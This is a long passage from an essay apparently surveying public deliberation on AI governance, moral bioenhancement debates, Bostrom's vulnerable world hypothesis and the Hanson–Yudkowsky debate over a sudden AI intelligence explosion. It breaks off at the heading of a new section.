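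The organisers' best defence is that participants choose much of the agenda. The Swiss members picked their own issues and gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. Their rating is good evidence that nobody pushed them, but people cannot criticise an organiser for omitting a subject they never heard about. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this problem for AI safety. Its author did not expect the subject to come up in most countries unless somebody introduced it. The post compares an early assembly on AI with a hypothetical climate assembly in the early 1970s that decided air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Politicians could later have cited the public's verdict as a reason to do nothing about climate change.

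The companies' question was narrower than either panel's. Anthropic and its partner invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and anyone who thought the company should not build more powerful models had no obvious way to say so. A consultation that can only lead to adoption is of little use to people who are unsure whether they want the product. Commercial sponsors have a reason to prefer narrow questions. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argued that involving the public would "ease anxiety, and boost adoption", much as members of Congress had hoped for nanotechnology in 2003.

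### What lay people can judge

Panels also face the objection that their members know too little. The American panelists learned quickly, raising their average score on six factual questions from 4 to 5.3 and becoming much surer of their correct answers. Their starting score was high, so either the test was easy or the volunteers already knew more than most people. Forecasting nanotechnology's effects also takes much more than knowing some facts about it. But Winner had told Congress that he could not judge the likelihood of the various scenarios and doubted that anyone could, so the experts' advantage in forecasting was smaller than it looked.

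In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) answered the objection by giving assemblies and officials different tasks. Xiyue argued that an assembly is well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It should not diagnose a technical failure, which requires speed, specialist training and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly has helped to set in advance. This resembles the line Collins and Evans drew between technical and political questions, but Xiyue also gives the public specific tasks before and after an emergency.

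Dividing the task between specialists and citizens works best when the specialists roughly agree on the facts. An assembly might accept a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster but not a one-in-a-thousand chance. If some specialists put the chance below one in a million and others put it above one in a thousand, the assembly's limit does not settle whether to go ahead. Its members would have to decide whom to believe, or how cautious to be when nobody knows. Lay people have as much standing as anyone to answer the second question.

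### Giving the advice some force

The best-supported objection is that nobody has to act on the result. This applies to the American forum, the Swiss assembly and the company trials. A government that organises its own panel does slightly better, because it asked for the advice. In November 2026 about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 European Union countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, with AI among their subjects. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reported that the Commission said the proposals would inform its work, a wording that leaves it free to ignore any of them.

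*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposed using federal purchasing to give a citizens' panel real influence. A council of 100 Americans, chosen at random for two-year terms, would spend three months learning about AI and then select three constitutions for AI models. AI developers, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would check how models trained on each one perform. Developers could ignore the council, but then they could not sell to federal agencies that required one of its constitutions.

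The plan answers the objection better than a promise to listen, because a developer that ignored the council would lose money. It also reduces the framing problem, since outsiders could propose constitutions that no company would have written. But the agency that checks the candidate constitutions would also help choose the training materials, so it would need the independence that critics found lacking elsewhere. The council could decide only how models should behave, not whether companies should build them.

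Giving panels more power would also require recruiting more representative members. An unbalanced panel does limited damage when it only gives advice. If the 2008 forum had been able to write binding rules, conservatives could fairly have asked why a group with only seven Republicans was making law for them. Voters don't elect panel members and can't remove them, so the case for giving panels power depends heavily on how closely their members resemble the public.

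### Proposals for a global assembly

National panels cannot represent people in other countries, who would also live with the consequences of advanced AI. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, called for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI. In early 2024 Landemore wrote of plans to launch a permanent global assembly at a United Nations summit that September. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described an assembly being set up with climate rather than AI as its first subject. In 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, published a white paper and pressed for community assemblies to feed into the United Nations' talks on AI governance.

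By August 2026 Landemore feared there might not be time to do this properly, and suggested three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do, and produce a draft constitution within months. Online discussions among people would then test and correct the draft. Finally, local and national assemblies would lead to a global one with the authority to ratify or replace the draft. She compared the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for violating.

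The first stage has obvious weaknesses, and Landemore discussed several of them. The companies would control the models that summarise the answers. She cited an Economist investigation of 25 leading models, which found that their answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries of a large international survey. People without internet access would be missing. She replied that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. But the correction often took more than a century, and she proposed the first stage because there may be only a few years.

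*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes a more specific purpose for a global assembly. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had said that development might need to slow down, but each company and each government feared that its rivals would carry on. Landemore and Tang compared this to a stag hunt, a game theory problem taken from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will settle for a hare.

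Suppose a shared slowdown is worth *S* to each country, racing is worth *h*, and holding back while others race is worth nothing. A country that thinks its rivals will hold back with probability *p* should do the same if *p* × *S* is greater than *h*. If *S* is 10 and *h* is 4, it needs to be more than 40 percent confident that the others will hold back. Landemore and Tang argued that this confidence could come from inspectors who verify what the companies are doing and from a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who work for the companies, under limits the companies define, would not convince a rival government, but an assembly that represents humanity and answers to no company or state might.

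Landemore and Tang's argument depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would gain most by racing while everyone else held back, so confidence in its rivals' restraint would not persuade it to stop. Vinge's story of two countries that each expect the first superhuman mind to bring final victory describes a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang reply that such a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that accepts this has a reason to want a trustworthy witness, but an assembly could influence a government that expects to win safely only by changing its mind about the danger.

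## Whether people are morally fit for powerful technology

The philosophers Ingmar Persson of the University of Gothenburg and Julian Savulescu of Oxford argued that human beings lack the moral capacity for the power they now have. Some of *Wired*'s readers had briefly said as much in 2000, but Persson and Savulescu made the case in full, first in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and then in a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Supporters of citizens' panels expect ordinary people to judge a dangerous technology well if they have time and good information. Persson and Savulescu argued that information is not enough, and concluded that scientists should look for drugs, genetic changes or devices that make people more moral, an approach they call moral bioenhancement.

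They worried that a few malicious people might use a powerful technology to kill everyone else, and that billions of ordinary people might slowly ruin the planet by neglecting a problem such as climate change. A remedy for one danger would not necessarily work for the other.

### A few people who could kill everyone

Persson and Savulescu (2008) begin with the premise that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. They cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, most of them within minutes, and wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives so quickly. John Harris, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, called this "manifestly absurd" in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He gave the example of Jasper Schuringa, who in December 2009 threw himself on a fellow passenger trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit with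 290 people on board. He added that giving 32 children a dose of polio vaccine on a sugar lump takes about as long as the shootings did.

Schuringa could save so many people only because somebody else had put them in danger. In their book, Persson and Savulescu illustrate how rare such opportunities are by noting that almost any driver in a city could kill several pedestrians today, but most drivers will never have the chance to save as many. Harris's example of vaccines shows that organised good can make up for a great deal of harm over time, but it could not make up for what Persson and Savulescu call ultimate harm, which makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever.

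Their next premise is that scientific progress gives this power to more and more people. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu, Thomas Douglas and Persson wrote that within a decade or two hundreds of thousands of people might be able to engineer a smallpox virus capable of wiping out humanity, and that it might take only one of them to do it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the group matters. Suppose each of *N* people has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In the table, *p* starts at one in a million, and the last column gives the risk if moral enhancement made each person ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe.

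| People with the means | Yearly risk | Yearly risk if everyone is ten times safer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A yearly risk of 10 percent adds up to about 65 percent over ten years. The table also shows that the proposed remedy is limited, because a tenfold improvement in morals only offsets a tenfold increase in the number of people with the means.

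Assuming independence raises the total when the group is large, because in reality a single fact might stop everybody. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody can make the virus, and that otherwise each person has a two-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe. Each person's overall chance is still one in a million, but the total for a million people falls from 63 to 43 percent. The total for 100,000 people hardly changes.

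The illustration also assumes that everyone is equally dangerous. This assumption has little effect on the total risk but a large effect on which remedy would work. If ten people out of 100,000 each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and the others have none, the yearly risk is still nearly 10 percent, and making the other 99,990 people kinder would not reduce it.

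Better morals would not prevent accidents either. Harris quoted the astronomer Martin Rees, who said that a global village will have global village idiots and that "just one could be too many". A well-meaning but careless biologist might release a virus that no malicious person could have made.

### Minds suited to small groups

The second danger comes from ordinary moral psychology rather than malice. In *Unfit for the future*, an article drawn from the book, Savulescu and Persson (2012) explained that for most of human history people lived in groups of no more than about 150. They could hurt their neighbours far more easily than help them, so a morality that mainly forbids causing harm served them well. People still feel worse about causing harm than about failing to prevent it. They care most about the near future and about family and friends, can empathise with only a few individuals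 at a time, and tend to mistrust strangers. They also feel less responsible for an outcome when many others contribute to it.

All of these dispositions are poorly suited to dealing with climate change. Each person's emissions make no noticeable difference, the worst effects will come late in the century, and most of the victims will live in poor countries far from the largest emitters. Savulescu and Persson compared the problem to that of villagers who share a pasture. A villager who keeps fewer cattle gains nothing unless enough others do the same, and trust that others will cooperate is harder to sustain among billions of strangers than in a village.

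Savulescu and Persson then applied this psychology to democracy. A government could force everyone to cut emissions at once, but politicians who proposed tough measures would probably lose the next election. Defenders of democracy sometimes answer with the jury theorem. If each of 10,001 voters independently has a 51 percent chance of choosing the better of two policies, the majority will choose it about 98 percent of the time. Savulescu and Persson replied that, by the same theorem, if bias lowers each voter's chance to 49 percent, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time, and a larger electorate will do even worse.

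The arithmetic is correct, but Savulescu and Persson inferred from the biases that voters would probably choose badly on climate and the environment; they did not measure how often voters are right. The theorem also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, and people who share newspapers, parties and prejudices do not. Without independence, near-certainty does not follow in either the hopeful version or the gloomy one.

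Democracies have sometimes acted for the distant future. In 1987 many of them signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although much of the benefit would go to people not yet born. Manufacturers could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, while fossil fuels had no similarly cheap replacement at the time. The treaty therefore suggests only that voters will accept a modest sacrifice for future people.

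### Drugs for better motives

Societies already try to improve people's morals through education. Savulescu and Persson wanted this to continue, but noted that teachers since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates had achieved only modest results while technology advanced enormously. They believed biomedical means could help because moral dispositions have a biological basis. *Reply to commentators on Unfit for the Future* (Persson and Savulescu, 2015) names altruism and a sense of justice as the main targets. It defines altruism as the ability to imagine being someone else, together with concern for that person's well-being for its own sake.

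Persson and Savulescu (2013), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, offered two kinds of evidence that both dispositions have a biological basis. Identical twins are strikingly alike in them, and women on average seem to have more empathy than men and commit fewer murders. They suggested making men more moral by making them more like women in empathy and aggression. The evidence about sex is weak, since parents also bring up boys and girls differently. Even if a trait has a biological basis, there may be no safe way to change it with a drug.

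No such drug exists, but Savulescu and colleagues pointed to existing medicines with less clear-cut effects. Oxytocin, the beta-blocker propranolol and some antidepressants can influence moral judgements or behaviour, and several countries offer sex offenders drugs that lower testosterone. These drugs can affect conduct, but none comes close to making a person care more about strangers a century from now, which the climate argument requires.

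Persson and Savulescu admitted that biomedical methods of moral enhancement might arrive too late or not at all. In 2008 they concluded from this that, until such methods exist, faster scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse, and that drugs that raise intelligence would add to the danger by speeding up that progress. Harris objected that people die every day of diseases that faster research might cure. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, read Persson and Savulescu as implying that scientists should slow down. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, added that a slowdown would delay the research needed for moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu replied in 2013 that society can have both kinds of enhancement and should direct some of the faster research towards moral improvement. This meets the objection, but only by giving up most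 of what was distinctive in the 2008 warning, since dangerous technologies would also develop faster.

### The freedom to fall

Harris mainly argued that virtue depends on the freedom to do wrong, because a person who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God describes this freedom when he says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris wrote that freedom is at least as precious as life, and that he hoped he would have the courage to choose it over survival.

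Persson and Savulescu answered with a dilemma. If a choice can be free even though earlier causes fully determine it, then a drug that causes better choices need not make them less free. If free choices are instead partly undetermined, then no drug can fully control them, and the freedom survives. They compared an enhanced person to a naturally kind person who could never bring herself to torture a child. She is physically able to do it, but her own motives rule it out, and nobody thinks she lacks freedom.

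The comparison works for a person who chooses the treatment, but Sparrow pointed out in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that freedom also depends on who has power over whom. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Sparrow argued that people whose motives a government can adjust are likewise at its mercy, even while it leaves them alone.

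In Savulescu and Persson's "God Machine" thought experiment, an enormously powerful computer reads everyone's intentions and intervenes only when someone is about to decide to commit an atrocity, by changing that decision. A person who never wants to commit an atrocity would never notice the machine. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argued that the machine would leave people with extensive freedom, and that saving victims justifies the restriction. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replied by asking whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it removes the possibility of choosing to try to be good.

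Persson and Savulescu are right that a murderer's freedom to murder matters little compared with the victim's life, and police already stop murders by force. But a police officer who stops an attack cannot rewrite the attacker's other wishes, while whoever controlled the God Machine could. Sparrow objects to that power even if it goes unused, so listing the freedoms the machine leaves alone does not answer his objection.

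The philosopher Vojin Rakić has defended voluntary treatment because it would avoid the problem. Michael Hauskeller, in *The Art of Misunderstanding Critics* (2016), thought it would fail. He doubted people would volunteer for a procedure designed to make them do things they do not now want to do, and was sure it would never reach those who threaten ultimate harm. Persson and Savulescu had written in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory.

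Hauskeller's point shows that voluntary treatment cannot protect against lone destroyers, but it is weaker against the climate argument. If 45 percent of voters support a costly but necessary law, treating another 6 percent would be enough to pass it, and the rest could decline. Compulsion is therefore hardest to avoid in the case of lone destroyers, even though universal treatment would be wasted on nearly everyone there.

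Treating only some people could also harm those who are treated. The philosopher Masahiro Morioka imagined six people in a lifeboat that can hold five. The only one who has taken the treatment jumps overboard, and five selfish people survive. Savulescu and colleagues answered that dying for bad people is not moral, and that a well-designed enhancement would include a sense of justice and a willingness to resist wrongdoing. Such an enhancement would be safer to take, but far more complicated than one that only made people kinder.

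### What counts as more moral

Sparrow also doubted that drugs of this kind would make anyone more moral. A sedative gas can stop an assault without improving the attacker. Whisky can give someone the courage to do the right thing, and ecstasy can make people feel compassion, but people don't call either a moral enhancement. Feelings such as compassion can also lead to bad conduct in some circumstances. For example, a judge overcome with sympathy for the defendant may forget the absent victim.

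On many accounts of morality, a good person acts for the right reasons, so their kindness has to respond to the facts. Sparrow wrote that "it would be a good drug, indeed" that produced love only for what deserves love. He thought that Savulescu and Persson had assumed, without saying so, that only better behaviour matters. Savulescu and Persson replied, with Douglas, that a drug might work by helping people learn. Reading Tolstoy can teach tolerance, and a treatment that made readers more receptive would leave the learning to them. This answers Sparrow's objection for drugs that aid reflection, but not for drugs that simply strengthen a feeling, which include most of their examples.

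A 2010 experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a moral change is an improvement, even when the change can be measured. The neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that raises levels of the brain chemical serotonin. The volunteers became less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, and less likely to punish an unfair partner in a game about dividing money. Someone who thinks only the number of lives saved matters would call the first change a moral decline. Someone who prizes mercy might welcome the second, while someone who prizes justice would regret it.

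Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, raised a related worry about upsetting the balance between the abilities that moral judgement draws on, including empathy, reasoning and a sense of fairness. A treatment that raises one of them far above the normal range may make a person's judgement worse. Agar was less troubled by treatments that bring an unusually callous person up to the normal level, because the rest of the mind is already adjusted to that level. Savulescu and colleagues agreed that no single trait is enough for everyone and that enhancement would usually have to alter several. This concession makes their view more plausible but the science harder, since researchers would have to find the right combination of changes for each person as well as the drugs to produce them.

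Harris preferred to improve knowledge and reasoning. He argued that racism rests largely on false beliefs, which education can correct, and that education, law and public disapproval had greatly reduced it over a century. Persson and Savulescu accepted that education helps, but noted that Harris himself called people "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. They also pointed to the 1990s massacres in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia as signs that hatred can return quickly. The lasting fall in open racism is good evidence that societies can improve without drugs, though the massacres are good evidence that this improvement depends on conditions that can change.

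Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher on whom Lewis Coyne has drawn in criticising the proposal, responded differently to the same danger. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas anticipated Persson and Savulescu's diagnosis. He argued that earlier ethics dealt with neighbours and the near future because human actions reached no further, and that technology had changed this. But he also worried about drugs that would make schoolchildren eager to learn or patients less aggressive, because they bypass a person's own reasons and treat a human being as something to manage. He advised giving a frightening forecast more weight than a hopeful one when the stakes are this high. For a treatment meant for the whole species, that means leaving human nature alone. Persson and Savulescu could apply the same rule to a plague or nuclear war and conclude that humanity must try everything, so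 the rule does not settle the disagreement.

### Morally limited people would have to run it

The same people whom Persson and Savulescu consider morally limited would have to design the moral enhancement, choose who receives it and decide what it should do. This objection appeared even on the blog of Savulescu's own research centre, the Uehiro Centre, in *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014). A worldwide programme would need principles and policies before anybody had received the treatment, so unenhanced people would have to write them.

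Savulescu and Persson had named this the "bootstrapping problem" themselves. They conceded that humans "in their current morally-inept state" would be in charge, but thought the situation desperate enough to justify research. Desperation is a fair reason to fund research, but governments have often used emergencies to excuse abuses, so it is a poor reason to trust whoever ends up with the results.

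Sparrow argued that a technology that reliably changes motives would also let an authoritarian government make its people docile, which is probably easier than making them good. He thought only a society with strong institutions and educated citizens who respect rights could use it safely, and that such a society could probably deal with war and climate change without it.

A society could be wise enough to adopt the treatment but not wise enough to do without it. Adopting it is one large decision, which a society might get right in a good decade, while preventing ultimate harm means making good decisions every year. Similarly, an alcoholic who cannot stay sober by willpower can still, on a good day, agree to take a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. But the alcoholic knows what the drug is for and who prescribed it, whereas a whole population would have to trust officials to keep to the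 treatment's original purpose long after the good decade had ended.

Sparrow wanted to change incentives instead. He blamed war, terrorism and climate change largely on political and economic inequality, and pointed out that some societies have controlled such dangers for long periods without altering anyone's brain. Savulescu and colleagues replied that they had never opposed social measures, and usually preferred them, but doubted that these could make the risk negligible. They are probably right about the risk from a lone person intent on mass destruction. Their position is weaker on climate change, because a tax can make people pollute less even if they remain selfish.

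### Whether experts and officials are any fitter

The argument seems to be a reason not to ask ordinary people about dangerous technology. Savulescu and Persson wrote that if humanity must have the power to end life on Earth, that power should be "entrusted only to those who are both morally enlightened and adequately informed". They did not say who those people are. Jonas had gone further in 1979, considering whether an autocratic elite might be better than a democracy at imposing sacrifices for the future.

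Specialists are better informed, but their moral psychology evolved in the same small groups as everyone else's, so the argument applies to them too. The hundreds of thousands of people who might one day be able to build a lethal virus would mostly be trained biologists. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, so no court tested the evidence.

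Professional ethicists do not seem to behave much better either. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). The ethicists were more likely to say that eating meat is wrong but not clearly less likely to eat it, and they were no more likely to vote or answer students' emails. The result supports Persson and Savulescu against Harris, because it suggests that knowing what is right does little to motivate people to do it. It also weakens the case for trusting a committee of moral experts with more power than anyone else.

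Officials who never face an election can ignore voters' impatience, which removes one of the obstacles to a climate law, but they still favour their own country and department. Small groups of well-briefed officials meeting in secret made most of the decisions that brought the world close to nuclear war. In *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) proposed ways to help judges, juries, government officials and members of ethics committees alike reach sound moral judgements more reliably, such as by improving their logic, openness to other views and awareness of bias.

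Sparrow feared that moral enhancement would make the inequality worse. Once scientists claimed to know which citizens were more moral, somebody would propose giving those citizens extra votes. Dictators, who already tend to think they deserve their power, would claim that tests proved it. Even a fraudulent science could help them, because a measurement of something as disputed as goodness is hard to refute.

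The evidence about human limits therefore gives little support to rule by experts. Where experts have an advantage, it comes from information, and panels of lay people can learn a good deal of it in a few weekends. Panel members also don't have to seek re-election. They are still biased towards the present, but a change in procedure may reduce that bias. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2017) describes a laboratory game in which groups could take more money for themselves or leave more for the groups that came after them. In the ordinary game, 28 percent of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60 percent when one member was assigned to speak for future generations. The stakes were small, but the result suggests that people can give more weight to the future without any change in their biology.

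### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom, an early subscriber to the Extropians list, started from a similar danger but looked to institutions for the remedy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom put down to luck more than to care. Nuclear weapons, for example, need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to obtain. He imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, so that a few angry people could destroy city after city.

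Bostrom argued that such a discovery would be ruinous under what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly doing what nearly everybody condemns. No authority can reliably make states cooperate. Human motives vary so much that a few people will want to cause destruction even if it greatly harms them too. Persson and Savulescu hoped to change the third feature. Bostrom also considered this, but the change would have to reach almost everyone to stop a weapon that one person can use. He therefore concentrated on the other two features, which preventive policing and global governance could address.

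In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings for signs of forbidden work, and officers review anything suspicious and intervene. Global governance would handle dangers from states, such as an arms race in which each side gains by striking first. Bostrom described what surviving a black ball would require, and acknowledged that the same powers could entrench a tyranny. He did not recommend building the surveillance system straight away.

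This approach avoids some problems with moral bioenhancement. The police need to agree only on which acts to prevent, not on what makes a good person, and rough versions of the equipment already exist. It also works on people who would refuse treatment. In the earlier illustration, stopping 99 percent of attempts would lower the yearly risk posed by a million people from 63 percent to about 1 percent. A yearly risk of 1 percent still adds up to 63 percent over a century, so the police would have to stop an even larger share of attempts.

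But the watchers would be morally limited people too, and they would know everything about everyone. Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master can interfere at will, and the same objection applies to a kind police force. In his letter to *Wired*, Vinge had already warned against bans that only the enforcers may break. A panel of citizens chosen by lot could audit the watchers, as juries check prosecutors, but only if the watchers had to show the panel what they see.

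## The singularity argued on blogs: Overcoming Bias and its critics

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgement, in November 2006. *Timeline of the rationality community* names 21 early contributors. At least five had taken part in the 1998 debate on the Extropians list: Hanson, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg. Many of the others were academic economists or philosophers. The philosopher Rebecca Roache was the only woman.

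Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored the blog. Bostrom had founded the institute in 2005 to study large questions such as existential risk, and Hanson was a research associate there. The connection lent Oxford's name to an argument that had developed on a hobbyists' mailing list, though the posts did not go through academic review.

### What a blog changed

A message to a mailing list reached the people who subscribed at the time. In June 2006 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to a draft chapter in which Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard's idea of building machines to value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky (2006) sent his reply, *Two draft papers*, to four mailing lists. The lists kept archives, but later readers had to find the right folder and piece the argument together from scattered messages.

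Each blog post had a named author, its own web address and a comment section. Authors could develop an argument over several weeks, linking each post to earlier ones, and search engines could bring in readers who had never heard of the Extropians. Any subscriber to the Extropians list could start a discussion, but on Overcoming Bias only contributors could publish posts, and everyone else could only comment on them.

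### Hanson's record of growth

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the singularity in June 2008 and argued about it most intensively that November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, enormous rise in one machine's intelligence.

Hanson began with economic history, arguing in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008) that growth had been fairly steady for long periods and had then jumped to a much faster rate. He measured growth by population in the hunting era and mainly by economic output in later ones.

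| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 60-fold to 250-fold |

Growth in the last row is faster than the other rows imply. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives a doubling time of three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. Even at the slower rate, an economy would grow sixteenfold in a year.

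Hanson thought only a cheap replacement for human labour could cause such a jump, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. A revolution in manufacturing would do far less, because manufacturing was under a tenth of the American economy. He expected the replacement to be "whole brain emulation", in which engineers scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working copy on a computer. The original machine might cost many billions of dollars to build, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands.

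Readers of the economics site Econlib (2008) were divided. One dismissed the forecast as extrapolation by people who knew no science. The economist Arnold Kling told another that recent growth would have looked just as ridiculous in 1500. Kling is right that growth can seem absurd and still happen. The forecast's weakness is that it rests on two well-documented jumps, too few to show how much such jumps vary. Hanson allowed for this, and put the chance that the pattern would break at between a quarter and a half.

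### A mind that redesigns itself

When Hanson and Yudkowsky met at a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. Yudkowsky admitted on the blog that this had never occurred to him, but then argued that past growth was the wrong evidence.

Yudkowsky's theory was about "optimization", by which he meant finding rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Shuffling a car's parts at random will almost never produce something that can travel. Natural selection and human thought can both produce such designs. Yudkowsky distinguished the designs from the process that produces them. Over hundreds of millions of years animals became far more complicated, while natural selection hardly changed. Science has advanced enormously in a few centuries, but scientists have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. He compared this to someone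 jumping from island to island whose legs never get stronger.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI that could rewrite its own code would improve its own intelligence and so start the intelligence explosion Good had described. The AI could pass from unimpressive to far beyond humanity in weeks or even hours. Historical growth rates would then be a poor guide, because human brains running at a constant speed had produced all of them. He made the same objection to people who extended Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman engineers.

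Yudkowsky responded to the old objection that each improvement might be harder to find than the last. He argued that natural selection had turned apes into humans under roughly constant pressure, apparently without needing exponentially more time for each step. This is useful evidence about the range of intelligence between apes and humans, but weak evidence about the range above humans, where the explosion would have to happen.

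Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's theory could be tested against the past. If changes to the designing process matter most, the biggest jumps in human growth after culture began should have come with writing and science, which changed how people think. In Hanson's figures, they came with farming and industry. Yudkowsky could answer that writing and science barely altered the brain, so neither tested his theory. But then history would contain no example of the process he was predicting. He conceded that his method could support only "loose, qualitative conclusions".

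### Engelbart's laboratory

On November 12, 2008, Hanson asked readers to imagine being investors considering a company called UberTool. It plans to develop tools that help improve one another, to keep the improvements secret, and to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The next day Hanson offered a real case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key ideas are not enough, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

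Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the minds of the people designing them. A mouse makes an engineer slightly faster at some tasks but not more intelligent. This distinction is fair, and it limits what we can conclude about AI from the example. But the example does show that a team can understand self-improvement, start years ahead of everyone else and still fail to keep its lead.

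### A few insights or thousands

On November 18 Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century, considered its risks almost unprecedented, and wanted somebody to work on making it safe. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Moving from 1 to 10 percent requires evidence that is eleven times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

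These numbers reflected a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how to think would matter most, while Hanson thought a mind is powerful mainly because it knows a great deal. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years typing common-sense facts into a database. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little. Yudkowsky proposed testing AI programs by replacing every English word in them with a meaningless label and seeing what they could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would turn out to know almost nothing about the real world.

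The number of insights matters because luck alone will rarely put one project far ahead when progress comes from thousands of small improvements. Suppose chance decides how many insights each project finds. If the average is 4, a typical project will be about 2 above or below it, or 50 percent. If the average is 10,000, the typical difference is about 100, or 1 percent.

Yudkowsky gave most weight to reasons a small lead might grow. If two projects both double their abilities every year, one that starts 1 percent ahead stays 1 percent ahead. But suppose greater ability also shortens the doubling time, so that a project 1 percent more capable needs about 1 percent less time to reach the explosive stage. If its rival is ten years from that stage, the leader gets there about five weeks earlier. Yudkowsky thought five weeks might be enough, while Hanson thought rivals would already have copied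 or bought most of what the leader knew.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also argued about how easily AI programs could copy what other programs had learned. Yudkowsky observed that the AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that none could use what another had learned. He expected that even two programs with the same design would be unable to read each other's concepts. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a standard one, which makes sharing easier.

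### How readers took part

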